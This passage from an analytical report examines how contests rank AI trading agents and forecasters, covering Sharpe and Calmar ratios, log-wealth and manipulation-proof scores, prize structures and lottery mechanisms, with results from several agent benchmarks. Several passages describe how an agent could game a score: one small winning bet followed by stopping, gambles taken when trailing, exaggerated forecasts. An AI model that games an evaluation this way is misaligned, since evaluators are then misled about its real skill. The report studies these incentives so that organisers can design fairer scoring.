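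A longer contest reduces the standard error, but slowly. Over LiveTradeBench's 50 trading days, the error was still about 2.2. If an agent's true annual ratio is 1, which would be very good for a fund, the evaluator needs about four years of returns before the expected result is two standard errors above zero.

Converting the ratio to annual terms can also mislead. The usual method is to multiply a monthly ratio by √12, which Lo shows is correct only in special circumstances. If a good month tends to follow another good month, the swings add up over the year instead of cancelling out, and the true annual ratio is lower than the converted one. In Lo's data, the conversion overstated the annual ratio by as much as 65% for one hedge fund, and correcting for this changed the ranking of funds dramatically.

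Lopsided returns make the error larger still. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, proposed a probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which gives the confidence that the true ratio exceeds some threshold S*:

confidence = Φ((S − S*)√(n − 1)/√(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4)).

Here Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability, γ₃ is the skew and γ₄ is the kurtosis, which measures how often extreme results occur. Suppose an agent has a monthly ratio of 0.3 over 24 months, and the threshold is zero. If its returns follow a bell curve (γ₃ = 0, γ₄ = 3), the confidence is 92%. If they have a strong negative skew (γ₃ = −2.5, γ₄ = 10), the confidence falls to 85%.

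This confidence isn't the probability that the agent has skill, which also depends on how common skilled agents are. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing the two among five common errors. The formula also has to estimate skew from the record, so it can't detect the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. For example, a record of twelve 1% gains has no skew.

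### Picking the best of many strategies

A developer who tries many versions of an agent and reports the best one will usually report a high Sharpe ratio, even if none of the versions has any skill. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over one year is about 1, so the best of 10 unskilled versions will have a ratio of about 1.5 on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by raising the threshold in their earlier formula from zero to the best ratio expected from luck alone. Suppose a developer reports a ratio of 3.0 after one year. If this was the only version tested, the confidence that the true ratio is above zero is about 99.9%. If it was the best of 100, the threshold rises to 2.5, and the confidence that the true ratio is above it is about 69%. Harvey (2013) instead proposes cutting the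 reported ratio by an amount that depends on how many strategies the researcher tested.

By the same reasoning, the best of six unskilled, independent traders in Alpha Arena's first season would have had an annual ratio of about 5.9 on average.

These corrections require the number of versions the developer tried. An organiser can count the entrants in a contest, but not the versions each developer tested and threw away. Versions that trade almost identically also shouldn't count as separate trials, so even an honest developer may struggle to work out the right number.

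### One good day can win

Recent tests of trading agents often report these ratios next to profit. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran each of four trading systems with five language models in August and September 2025. Once a day, each agent could bet on a price rise, bet on a fall or do neither. The table shows five of the 20 results for bitcoin.

| System and model | Return | Annual volatility | Sharpe ratio |
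|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFundAgent, GPT-4.1 | +0.44% | 1.1% | 2.45 |
| TradeAgent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.02% | 24.3% | 1.33 |
| DeepFundAgent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| TradeAgent, GPT-4.1 | −5.65% | 28.8% | −1.07 |
| TradeAgent, GPT-4o | −5.05% | 7.5% | −4.09 |

The agent with the best ratio gained less than half a percent. Its figures are consistent with holding a position on only one of the 42 trading days. If an agent gains r on one day and nothing on the other n − 1, its average daily return is r/n and its standard deviation is r/√n. The daily ratio is therefore 1/√n, whatever the size of the gain. Annualized, this is √(252/42) = 2.45.

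Qian and colleagues present the ratio of 2.45 as a sign that the agent's memory helps it adapt to volatile markets, but one lucky day would have produced the same ratio. A version of the system that combined the five models' votes lost 0.54% and had a ratio of −2.45, which a single losing day would produce. An agent with no edge could aim for 2.45 by making one small bet that is very likely to win and then stopping.

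In the bottom two rows, TradeAgent lost more money with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-4o, and its drawdown was nearly twice as large. Its ratio was still much better, because the loss was divided by a volatility almost four times as high. This flaw could affect much of a ranking, since so many AI agents have lost money in trading tests. The agent that took no position did better than 15 of the 20, which is fair, because most of the others lost money.

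The Calmar ratio is even less reliable over short periods. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a month of American share prices. One agent gained 5.83% with a largest drawdown of 0.99%. Its annualised return was therefore 99%, which divided by the drawdown gives a Calmar ratio of about 100. That agent had invested only 27% of its money on average, and the researchers had fed it fake news. Another agent gained 11.59% but had lower Sharpe and Calmar ratios.

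Such results are easier to interpret if the evaluator also reports how much an agent trades. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the proportion of money held in cash and how often an agent declines to trade. In one of its tests on Chinese shares, a model that saw only disguised company names, with no prices, kept all its money in cash and returned 0.00%. The same model lost 1.83% when it could research the disguised shares and 3.76% when it had to choose from a prepared list. Holding cash gave the best result of the three, but that result doesn't show whether the model can pick shares.

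Zhu and colleagues also split the returns of ten models into the parts that came from the general market, from broad styles such as favouring volatile shares, and from choosing particular shares. Market and style explained most of the returns. The share-picking result was close to zero for one model and negative for the other nine. A Sharpe ratio combines all three parts, so it can reward a model for being in a rising market.

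### A test with options

Selling options is a standard way to inflate a Sharpe ratio, and it can produce a record like the insurer's. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three kinds of option trading, using market data from 2025, but the agents mostly made the opposite kind of bet.

In the first task, the models held shares all year and either bought put options to protect them or sold call options to earn fees. LiveOption compared each result with holding the same shares without options. The average information ratio was negative for all eight models in both versions of the task.

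That result depends on the benchmark. When Luo and colleagues instead compared the models with a fixed rule for selling calls, the models' returns were 17.5 percentage points better on average. The same models did badly against plain shares, so an information ratio means little unless the reader knows the benchmark.

A score based only on drawdown would have ranked a different model first. When the task was to protect the shares, GPT-5.6 Terra reduced the largest drawdown by 9.2 percentage points, more than any other model. But its return was 13.7 points lower than that of the shares alone, the worst result of the eight models. Llama 3.3 70B reduced the drawdown by 6.9 points, but for four of the five stocks, it held fewer shares than it was supposed to on 58 to 246 of the 250 trading days. Some of its lower risk may have come from holding fewer shares.

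The other two tasks were short bets, either around a company's earnings report or on options that expired the same day. For these, LiveOption drops the Sharpe ratio and reports the mean and median return, the share of winning bets and how often a model declined to trade. Every model's median return was negative in both tasks, but the models together had 38 unusually large gains and only five unusually large losses. The agents mostly bought options that usually expired at a loss and occasionally paid off, like the lottery agent's bets.

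In the same-day task, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M3 both had a mean return of +0.14% per session, but GPT-OSS's median was −3.20% and MiniMax's was −0.26%. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the standard deviation was about 7% for GPT-OSS and 3% for MiniMax. Dividing by risk would therefore separate the two models, giving MiniMax more than twice the Sharpe ratio, even though neither mean was clearly different from zero. Both means turned negative when Luo and colleagues used realistic trading costs.

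A further experiment shows how easily a low drawdown can be mistaken for good risk control. Luo and colleagues removed some of the information that three of the models received, including figures that show how an option's value responds to the market. The average largest drawdown in the same-day task fell from 4.4% to 1.0% because the models traded less, not because they had become better at managing risk. They made about four trades a session instead of 30, and one didn't trade at all in 96% of its sessions.

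## What changes when large losses cost more than equal gains earn?

A ratio of profit to risk penalises an agent for uneven returns. A concave score instead adds less for each further unit of money, so a loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it. The best-known example is the log-wealth score, the logarithm of final balance over starting balance, averaged over runs. With natural logarithms, a run that turns 100 into 150 scores 0.41, and one that turns 100 into 50 scores −0.69. An agent that loses half its money in one run has to double its money in another to bring its average score back to zero.

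KellyBench uses this logarithm as its reward. After each matchday, the agent receives the logarithm of its new balance divided by its old one. Over a season, these rewards sum to the logarithm of the final balance divided by the starting one, because the balances in between cancel out. Grady and colleagues chose this reward because the Kelly stake maximises its expected value. However, their main results table lists the models in order of average return, which is a mean-profit score. A developer who trains an agent on the reward is therefore optimising a different score from the one used to order the table.

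The expected reward from a single bet is the growth rate g(f) used earlier to derive the Kelly stake, so that stake also maximises the expected reward. Over 20 rounds of the even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the expected log-wealth score is 0.30 if the bettor stakes 10% of the balance each round and 0.40 at the Kelly stake of 20%. The score falls to −0.05 at a 40% stake and −1.69 at 60%, although the mean balance keeps rising with the stake.

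A fair gamble always lowers the expected score. If an agent stakes a share s of its money on a fair coin toss, the expected change is

½ log(1 + s) + ½ log(1 − s) = ½ log(1 − s²),

which is below zero for any stake. Staking half the balance costs 0.14 on average. The same is true of every strictly concave score, because the average of two points on a curve that bends downwards lies below the curve.

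### A single run keeps its place in the ranking

Taking logarithms of final balances doesn't change their order. If the lottery agent ends a run with 600 and the steady agent with 110, their log scores are 1.79 and 0.10, and the lottery agent is still first. A winner-take-all ranking of single runs therefore rewards gambling just as much when it uses logarithms. KellyBench's 120 daily rewards don't change this, because they add up to the logarithm of one final balance. Ranking agents by their best run, or by the median of an odd number of runs, also gives the same order with or without logarithms.

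Even a bettor who always uses the Kelly stake has a reason to gamble if only finishing ahead counts. Robert Bell and Thomas Cover proved in 1980 that such a bettor can guarantee at least an even chance of finishing ahead of any single rival by taking a fair lottery first. The bettor swaps the starting 100 for a random sum between 0 and 200, with every sum equally likely, and then bets as usual. *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof using R, the rival's final balance divided by what the Kelly bettor would have had without the lottery. Kelly betting keeps the average of R at or below 1. The lottery multiplies the Kelly bettor's balance by a number between 0 and 2, and the rival keeps up only if that number is no larger than R. For any given R, the chance of this is at most R/2, so the overall chance is at most one half.

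Two equal players use this same lottery in Seel and Strack's contest. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (Garivaltis, 2019) finds that two traders who care only about finishing ahead both use the Kelly stake and add the lottery. If one trader leaves it out, a rival can finish ahead 99% of the time by first taking a fair gamble that turns 100 into either 101 or nothing, then copying that trader's every trade.

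The lottery lowers the expected log-wealth score by 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, which is the same reduction as giving away 26% of the money. That reduction would cancel about three quarters of the Kelly bettor's expected score over 20 rounds of the 60% bet. Ramdas writes that Bell and Cover declined to recommend the lottery in practice.

### Averaging over runs

Taking logarithms of the balances changes the ranking only when an evaluator averages the logarithms over several runs. If the lottery agent wins once in five runs, its average balance is 120, but its average logarithm is minus infinity because the other four runs ended with nothing. The table shows how often different agents beat the steady agent in a five-run test.

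| Agent | Ahead by average balance | Ahead by average log |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 60% | 0.01% |
| Leveraged | 40% | 21% |
| Insurer | 40% | 40% |
| Fair bet for 111 or nothing | 59% | 59% |
| Bold | 96% | 80% |

The log-wealth score almost eliminates the lottery agent's chance, but it does nothing about the insurer or the bet for 111, because these gambles usually succeed and a score can't penalise a loss that hasn't happened. More runs would help, since after 30 the insurer has less than a 1% chance of a clean record and the agent that bets for 111 has about a 4% chance.

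Scoring by logarithms also makes the bold agent's skill harder to detect, because its occasional 60% loss counts for much more. The bold agent's expected lead over the steady agent reaches two standard errors after 9 runs using average balance, but takes 52 runs using average log.

### When one run ends with nothing

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single ruined run makes a model's whole average minus infinity. Three of KellyBench's five models had at least one such run and would tie for last place. GLM-5, which went broke once, would rank no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went broke three times. The cause of the ruin wouldn't matter either, so Kimi K2.5's garbled command would count as much as deliberately betting everything.

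The simplest fix is a floor, which counts any balance below some minimum as that minimum. Grady and colleagues describe enough individual runs to work out the effects of different floors.

| Floor, as a share of starting money | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.90 | −1.53 | −2.00 |
| 1% | −1.36 | −2.91 | −2.92 |
| 0.1% | −1.82 | −4.29 | −3.84 |

Gemini scores higher than Kimi if the floor is above a threshold of just under 1%, and lower if it is below. Gemini had more ruined runs, but Kimi's surviving runs were much worse. The lower the evaluator sets the floor, the more the ruined runs count. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never came near any of these floors, and GPT-5.4 stays slightly ahead, at about −0.11 against −0.15.

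A floor also brings back some of the reward for gambling, because an agent near it has little score left to lose. Suppose the floor is 10 and an agent that started with 100 has 12 left. Keeping the 12 scores −2.12, while a fair coin toss for 24 or nothing scores −1.86 on average, so the agent should take the toss. Some fair gamble raises the expected score whenever the balance is below about 2.7 times the floor. A low floor keeps this range small, but it lets one ruined run dominate the average. With a floor of 0.1% of the starting balance, a single ruin in five runs lowers the score as much as cutting all five balances by three quarters.

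An evaluator could instead report the share of ruined runs separately and average the logs of the rest, but neither figure should be used alone. Among the three models with ruined runs, Gemini has the best average log in its surviving runs, −0.36, but only two of its runs survived. The cutoff for ruin is also somewhat arbitrary, since a Kimi run that fell from £220 to £25 counts as surviving.

A third option is expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 20%. It stays finite when an agent goes broke, and a fair gamble can never raise its true value. But it ignores all the better outcomes. For the six agents from the start of this report, the average balance in the worst 20% of outcomes is 110 for the steady agent, 100 for the idle one, 60 for the bold one, 40 for the leveraged one, 20 for the insurer and 0 for the lottery agent. The bold agent ranks below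 the idle one even though it has the best bet, and averaging expected shortfall equally with the mean balance would only tie them. Expected shortfall is therefore more useful as a warning next to the main score than as the score itself.

In a five-run test, the worst 20% is the single worst run. By that measure, the three KellyBench models that went broke would still tie at −100%.

### A measure that managers can't game

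The logarithm is only one of many concave scores. The economist Paul Samuelson often objected that log-optimal betting suits one specific attitude to risk, as *A Note on Universal Bilinear Portfolios* (2019) recalls. The manipulation-proof measure that Ingersoll, Goetzmann and their co-authors published in 2007 lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise losses. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula:

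Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × log(average of [(1 + r)/(1 + c)]^(1 − ρ)).

Here r is the agent's return in each period, c is the return on cash, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The number ρ sets risk aversion, and a higher ρ penalises losses more. The result, Θ, is the guaranteed annual return above cash, compounded continuously, that would earn the same score.

Four requirements determine the measure's formula. The measure must rise with returns, so that an agent gets credit for a free profit. It must be concave, so that more leverage or needless risk doesn't improve the score. It must treat each period separately, so that an agent can't gain by changing its stakes after a lucky or unlucky start, as it can with the Sharpe ratio. Finally, an agent with no special information should score best by holding the benchmark, such as a broad share index, which is why the formula uses a power.

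Suppose the bold agent plays for six years with average luck, gaining 60% in five of them and losing 60% in one, while cash earns nothing. With ρ = 2, the formula averages the inverses of the yearly growth factors:

5/6 × 1/1.6 + 1/6 × 1/0.4 = 0.9375.

Θ is then −log 0.9375 = 0.065, equivalent to a guaranteed gain of 6.7% a year. With ρ = 4, the formula averages the cubes of those inverses, which gives 2.81. Θ is then −(log 2.81)/3 = −0.34, equivalent to a guaranteed loss of 29% a year.

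The next table applies the same calculation to all six agents. Each figure is the guaranteed balance that would score the same as the agent's gamble. Setting ρ to 0.5 is equivalent to averaging the square roots of balances, and as ρ approaches 1 the measure becomes the average logarithm.

| Agent | ρ = 0.5 | Logarithm | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 134 | 127 | 107 | 71 |
| Steady | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
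| Idle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leveraged | 93 | 86 | 73 | 56 |
| Insurer | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four versions rewards an agent for gambling without an edge, but the bold agent's rank depends on the version. It ranks first by the square root and the logarithm, second with ρ = 2 and below the idle agent with ρ = 4. With ρ = 2, the bold agent could regain first place by staking 38 instead of 60, which would raise its figure to 115. With ρ = 4, no stake on this bet would beat the steady agent's certain 10%. Organisers should announce ρ before the test so that agents can adjust their stakes to it.

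The square root also avoids the infinite penalty for ruin and distinguishes the insurer from the lottery agent, but it tolerates very large bets. On the even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the average score is highest at a stake of 38%, almost twice the Kelly stake and close to the point where long-run growth stops.

Rankings of real funds can also change with ρ. Rácz calculated the measure for 32 Hungarian investment funds from 2010 to 2017. The OTP Supra fund, which had the second-highest return and the fourth-highest volatility, fell from second with ρ = 2 to seventh with ρ = 4. The steadier Concorde Columbus fund rose from sixth to fifth, and OTP EMDA fell from eighth to sixteenth.

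Ingersoll and colleagues used values of ρ from 2 to 4. They also derived ρ from a benchmark by dividing its expected return above cash (in logarithms) by the variance of its logarithmic return. For an index that returns 7% a year on average with a standard deviation of 16%, when cash earns 2%, this gives about 1.9. The fund-rating company Morningstar uses a similar score. According to *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025), its ranking amounts to maximising the expected value of 1 − 1/W², where W is wealth, which corresponds to ρ = 3.

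The manipulation-proof measure is calculated from each period's return, so it can rank two single runs in a different order than profit does, which a logarithm can't. Starting from 100, an agent that gains 30% and then loses 15% ends with 110.5, and an agent that gains 2% twice ends with 104. With ρ = 4, the second agent scores higher. But a prize for the highest score would still encourage gambles that usually raise the score.

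### Quant-Arena gives less credit for both gains and losses

A score can give diminishing credit for gains without making losses cost more. In October 2026, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Quant-Arena*, asked nine AI models to write programs that pick Chinese shares. The models developed their programs on data from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then ran one final version of each on 2024. The largest part of the published formula scores a program's annual return minus the market's, r, as

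½ × (1 + r/(0.3 + |r|)).

Matching the market scores 0.5. Beating it by 30 percentage points scores 0.75, and beating it by 60 scores 0.83, so the second 30 points add only 0.08. Trailing by 30 points scores 0.25, and trailing by 60 scores 0.17, so the additional loss lowers the score by only 0.08 too. The formula is concave for gains and convex for losses.

This part of the score can therefore reward gambles with no expected gain. Suppose a program beats the market by 10 points in five years out of six and trails it by 50 points in the other. Its average excess return is zero, but its expected score is 0.55, higher than the 0.5 for matching the market. A program that is 20 points behind scores 0.30, but taking an even chance of catching up or ending 40 points behind would raise its expected score to 0.36. This incentive to gamble when behind matters because 37 of the 38 runs that could revise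 their programs after feedback trailed the market in 2024.

The formula also includes the Sharpe ratio, the quality of the share rankings and the variety of data the program uses, which may offset some of this. It covers only the two development years, which count for 30% of the total. The other 70% comes from 2024, and the researchers haven't published how they combine that year's results. Keeping the method secret makes the score harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the score rewards gambling.

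Only one run, by GPT-6 Sol, beat the market in 2024. It returned 18.4% against the market's 17.1%, though at one point it was down 35.9% from its peak. Another GPT-6 Sol run kept 95% of its money in cash on average, returned 8.6% and never fell more than 2.8%. The cautious run got the higher total, 51.1 against 49.8, because the other had done much worse in the development years. On 2024 alone, the run that beat the market scored higher, by 52.2 to 49.3.

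### Idle agents and skilled overbettors

An agent that never bets has a log-wealth score of zero. An agent that bet pennies all season in KellyBench would score close to zero and finish above all five models, as it would if they were ranked by average return.

An agent that finds an edge can still score below zero by betting too much. In Garivaltis's formula for continuous trading, growth at twice the Kelly stake is no better than the return on cash. In one of his examples, a share has an average growth rate of 24% a year, but its price swings so widely that the Kelly stake is half one's money. A trader who puts everything into it has an expected log-wealth score of zero, the same as a trader who never looked for a good share and held cash. An evaluator with a record of the bets can distinguish the two by replaying the bets with smaller stakes. A bettor who stakes 40% on each round of the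 60% bet has an expected score of −0.05 over 20 rounds, but the same bets at a 10% stake would score 0.30.

A share-trading agent that mostly holds cash will look good whenever prices fall. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six models on American shares and found that all of them lost less than the market in 2022 because they held less stock. It advises people who fund trading agents to ask what fraction of its money an agent keeps in stocks, and how much it earns beyond what that market exposure explains.

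The manipulation-proof measure cannot penalize a rare disaster that is missing from the record, whatever the value of ρ. If the previous section's strategy earns its steady 1% a month for a year without a disaster, it scores about 12% a year at every level of risk aversion.

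## Which contest rules let skill show in the ranking?

Changing the score does little to prevent gambling if only first place counts, because a prize for the highest score still encourages gambles that usually succeed. Organisers can also change rules such as how many entrants win a prize, how long they play and how much they may stake.

### More than one prize

In Seel and Strack's contest between equal players, the chance of winning the single prize rises linearly with a player's final balance. Nutz and Zhang show that with several prizes and fair bets, the expected prize also rises linearly. If the prizes for n players add up to 1 and last place gets nothing, a player who stops at the starting balance x0 can expect the average prize, 1/n, so a player who stops at x can expect x/(n·x0).

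The expected prize also depends on how many rivals the player beats. If a share y of final balances lie below x, each rival finishes lower with probability y. Multiplying the prize for each rank, Rₖ, by the chance of finishing there and adding up gives

g(y) = Σ Rₖ × C(n − 1, k − 1) × y^(n−k) × (1 − y)^(k−1),

where C(n − 1, k − 1) counts the possible sets of rivals who finish higher. The two expressions must be equal, so

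x = n·x0·g(y).

With six players who each start with 100 and a single prize, g(y) = y⁵, so the median balance (y = ½) is 600/32, or about 19. If the top five instead each get a fifth of the prize money, a player's expected prize is a fifth of the chance of not finishing last, so g(y) = (1 − (1 − y)⁵)/5. The median is then 600 × (31/32)/5, or about 116. The mean is 100 in both cases.

The next table gives the results for other numbers of equal prizes. The last column shows how many contests the bold agent needs for a 95% chance of winning more prizes than one particular rival, which is a rough measure of how well the prizes reveal skill. It assumes that the bold agent, which has a mean balance of 140, plays against five unskilled gamblers who follow the equilibrium strategy.

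| Equal prizes for | Highest balance | Median balance | Average balance in first place | Chance of losing 90% or more | Contests needed to show skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | 600 | 19 | 327 | 44% | 160 |
| Top two | 300 | 56 | 245 | 31% | 60 |
| Top three | 200 | 100 | 188 | 19% | 25 |
| Top four | 150 | 122 | 148 | 9% | 16 |
| All but last | 120 | 116 | 120 | 2% | 170 |

Rewarding all but the last player prevents most of the ruin but reveals almost nothing about skill. The steady agent wins a prize 92% of the time, the bold agent 89% and an idle agent 83%. With three prizes, the bold agent wins one 70% of the time, the steady agent 55% and the idle agent 50%. The best number of prizes depends on the agents, but in this example rewarding the top half or top two thirds works far better than either extreme.

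This fits Fang and Noe's finding that promoting some people who are unlikely to deserve it can make promotion depend more on ability overall, because contestants then have less reason to gamble.

Spreading the prizes helps most when the available bets lose money. With a single prize, six players betting 2 at a time on red at roulette end with about 60 on average. Nutz and Zhang's formula gives an average of about 97 if every player except the last wins a prize, because the players would stop betting much sooner.

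Adding prizes makes the gambles smaller but does not remove the reason to gamble. If six players each hold 100 and all but the last-placed player win a prize, each has an 83% chance of a prize when nobody bets. If one of them takes a fair bet that leaves them with either 101 or nothing, their chance rises to 99%.

The share of contestants who win also affects which kind of gamble they choose. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) shows that when all winners get equal prizes and fewer than half the contestants win, they choose gambles with positive skew, like the lottery agent's. When more than half win, they choose negative skew, like the insurer's. In an experiment, participants built their own spread of possible results, subject to a fixed average. As predicted, they chose lottery-like spreads when the prizes were concentrated at the top and insurer-like ones when the prizes were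 spread out. An organiser who rewards nearly everyone may therefore see few bankruptcies in a short test and wrongly conclude that the agents are taking little risk.

A consolation prize for last place can encourage gambling, even when it is taken from the first prize. Suppose four players compete for prizes of 6, 2, 2 and 0, and the organiser moves 1 from first place to last, making the prizes 5, 2, 2 and 1. Everyone now gets at least 1, so the players are competing only for the remaining 4, 1, 1 and 0. First place's share of the amount at stake rises from 60% to 67%, so players take more risk.

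A single prize is still the right choice for an organiser who wants the highest top result. In the table, first place averages 327 with one prize and 120 with five. Nutz and Zhang find that, when bets are fair, an organiser who instead wants the highest possible result from the fifth-best of ten players should reward the top seven equally.

### Why ranked forecasters exaggerate

In a forecasting contest, entrants state the probability of each event, and the organiser scores each forecast once the outcome is known. A common score is 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster rewarded in proportion to this score does best on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

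A prize for the highest score removes that incentive. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance.

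By the first forecaster's own beliefs, the exaggeration lowers the average score only slightly, from 0.84 to about 0.82. A fund manager or trading agent makes the same tradeoff when accepting a slightly worse average for a much better chance of first place.

Forecasters do this in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. Landgraf modelled both the games and rivals' likely submissions, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

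### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, no rule can always make honesty strictly the best choice. With one event and the rivals' forecasts fixed, a forecast can have only four effects: the forecaster wins whatever happens, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible forecasts, so many of them must have the same effect, and a forecaster loses nothing by switching between those.

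Their solution is to give better forecasters a better chance in a lottery. Under the Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, or ELF, each of n forecasters wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The scores must lie between 0 and 1 so that no forecaster's probability of winning is negative. These probabilities always add up to 1. Forecasters can't change each other's scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score, which they do by reporting honestly.

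In the example, honest forecasts of 80% and 90% score 0.96 and 0.99 if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.19 if it doesn't. The 80% forecaster therefore has a 48.5% chance of winning the lottery if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't. Believing the event is 80% likely, that forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time. Reporting 95% instead would lower this to 49.4%.

However, ELF often picks the worse forecaster. If the true probability is 90%, a forecaster who reports 90% beats one who reports 80% only 50.5% of the time. In a contest with n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 300 would win less than 1% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, in a broad class of rules that reward honest reporting, none can do better without sometimes favouring the less accurate forecaster.

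I-ELF, a lottery method proposed for contests with many independent events, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough events, it almost always picks the best forecaster, but it can need a very large number of them. If every event has a 90% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 90% needs about 27,000 events for a 95% chance of winning more lotteries than one who always says 80%. Adding up the scores instead would need about 100 events, provided both forecasters stayed honest.

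An organiser could also draw the winner of a profit contest by lottery. For play-money contests, Witkowski and colleagues mention giving each entrant a chance of winning proportional to their final balance. If the total amount of money is fixed, a fair gamble then leaves an entrant's overall chance of winning unchanged.

The total isn't fixed when each AI agent has its own account, but the rule still works fairly well. Against five idle rivals, an idle agent has a 17% chance of winning, the lottery agent 9%, the steady agent 18% and the bold agent 21%. The rule still rewards overbetting on a good bet. For a single round of the even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the stake with the best chance of winning the draw is about 61% of the balance, three times the Kelly stake. An agent can also gain a little by betting against the crowd, because its balance gives it a larger share of the draw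 when its rivals have lost money.

### When the best forecaster plays safe

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that exaggeration doesn't always fade as the number of events grows, even though luck then matters less. A forecaster who is far better than the rest can gain by hedging, the opposite of exaggerating.

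In their example, every event has either a 10% or a 90% chance, and one forecaster knows which. The others don't know and report 50% every time. With 32 or more events, the informed forecaster has a better chance of winning by reporting 70% instead of 90%, and 30% instead of 10%.

This is because a bold forecast loses more when the unlikely result happens. To beat a rival who always says 50%, a forecaster who reports 90% needs more than 70% of the events to go the expected way, while one who reports 70% needs more than 60%. Reporting 70% lowers the informed forecaster's average score, but their lead is large enough that they can give up some of it.

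However, the risk of losing that hedging removes is already tiny. If the rivals stick to 50% over 32 events, the informed forecaster loses about once in 1,200 contests when honest and about once in 180,000 when hedging. The ranking is right almost every time in both cases, although the published forecasts are wrong by 20 points. Monroe and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that with enough events the best forecaster still wins with high probability even if nobody is honest.

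Monroe and colleagues prove that in a contest between two forecasters, both will be nearly honest if each is unsure what the other will report and neither expects to win easily. With more than two strong forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, so each again has a reason to exaggerate.

Entrants who can see the leaderboard know which way to distort their forecasts. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a World Cup forecasting contest in the mathematics department at the University of York. MacKay was leading with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. In later tournaments with a logarithmic score, some players put all their probability on one outcome near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity. They had little to lose, because an infinitely bad score was no worse for them than any other score that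 missed first place.

MacKay therefore recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and not giving the whole prize to the winner. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less on the leaderboard. A trading agent can't submit all its trades in advance because it has to react to prices, but an organiser can hide the rankings until the end. That stops a trailing agent from timing a last gamble to overtake the leader. Hiding the rankings doesn't stop all gambling, since players in Seel and Strack's contest gamble without seeing one another's balances.

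### How many questions does it take?

Luck can decide a large contest even if nobody tries to exploit the rules. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 forecasters who each answered 100 questions. Their typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

In a contest between two forecasters, the more accurate one usually wins. If one is typically off by 10 points and the other by 15, the first wins a 100-question contest about 78% of the time.

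This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, as if they were a single contestant. Less accurate forecasters make many different errors, and some of those errors happen to match the outcomes. Suppose all 100 events have a 50% chance, and the score is the sum of squared errors, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster always scores 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Someone who randomly says 30% or 70% averages 29, but with many such people in the contest, a few will score well below 25 by luck.

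The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters were more likely to win, though less so than one might expect. The simulation also assumed that forecasters' errors are independent. Real forecasters often read the same evidence and make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer lucky outliers.

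A trading contest could easily have the same problem. If ten careful agents hold similar portfolios, they finish close together, and one of several erratic agents may finish above them all.

MacKay calculates how long luck can decide a contest between two forecasters. Suppose one always gives the true probability and the other is always 10 percentage points off, on events with about a 50% chance. The error worsens the second forecaster's score by 0.01 a question on average, but luck makes the difference between their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1 a question. Over N questions, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 0.1/√N. After 100 questions it is 0.01, the same as the average effect of the error, so the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning. After 400 questions the standard deviation is 0.005, and that chance falls to about 2%.

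Smaller differences in skill take many more questions to show. Compared with a forecaster who is 10 points off, one who is 5 points off has a quarter of the average score penalty, but the random variation in the score difference is only halved. It therefore takes 400 questions to reduce the chance of beating the perfect forecaster to 16%, and 1,600 to reduce it to 2%.

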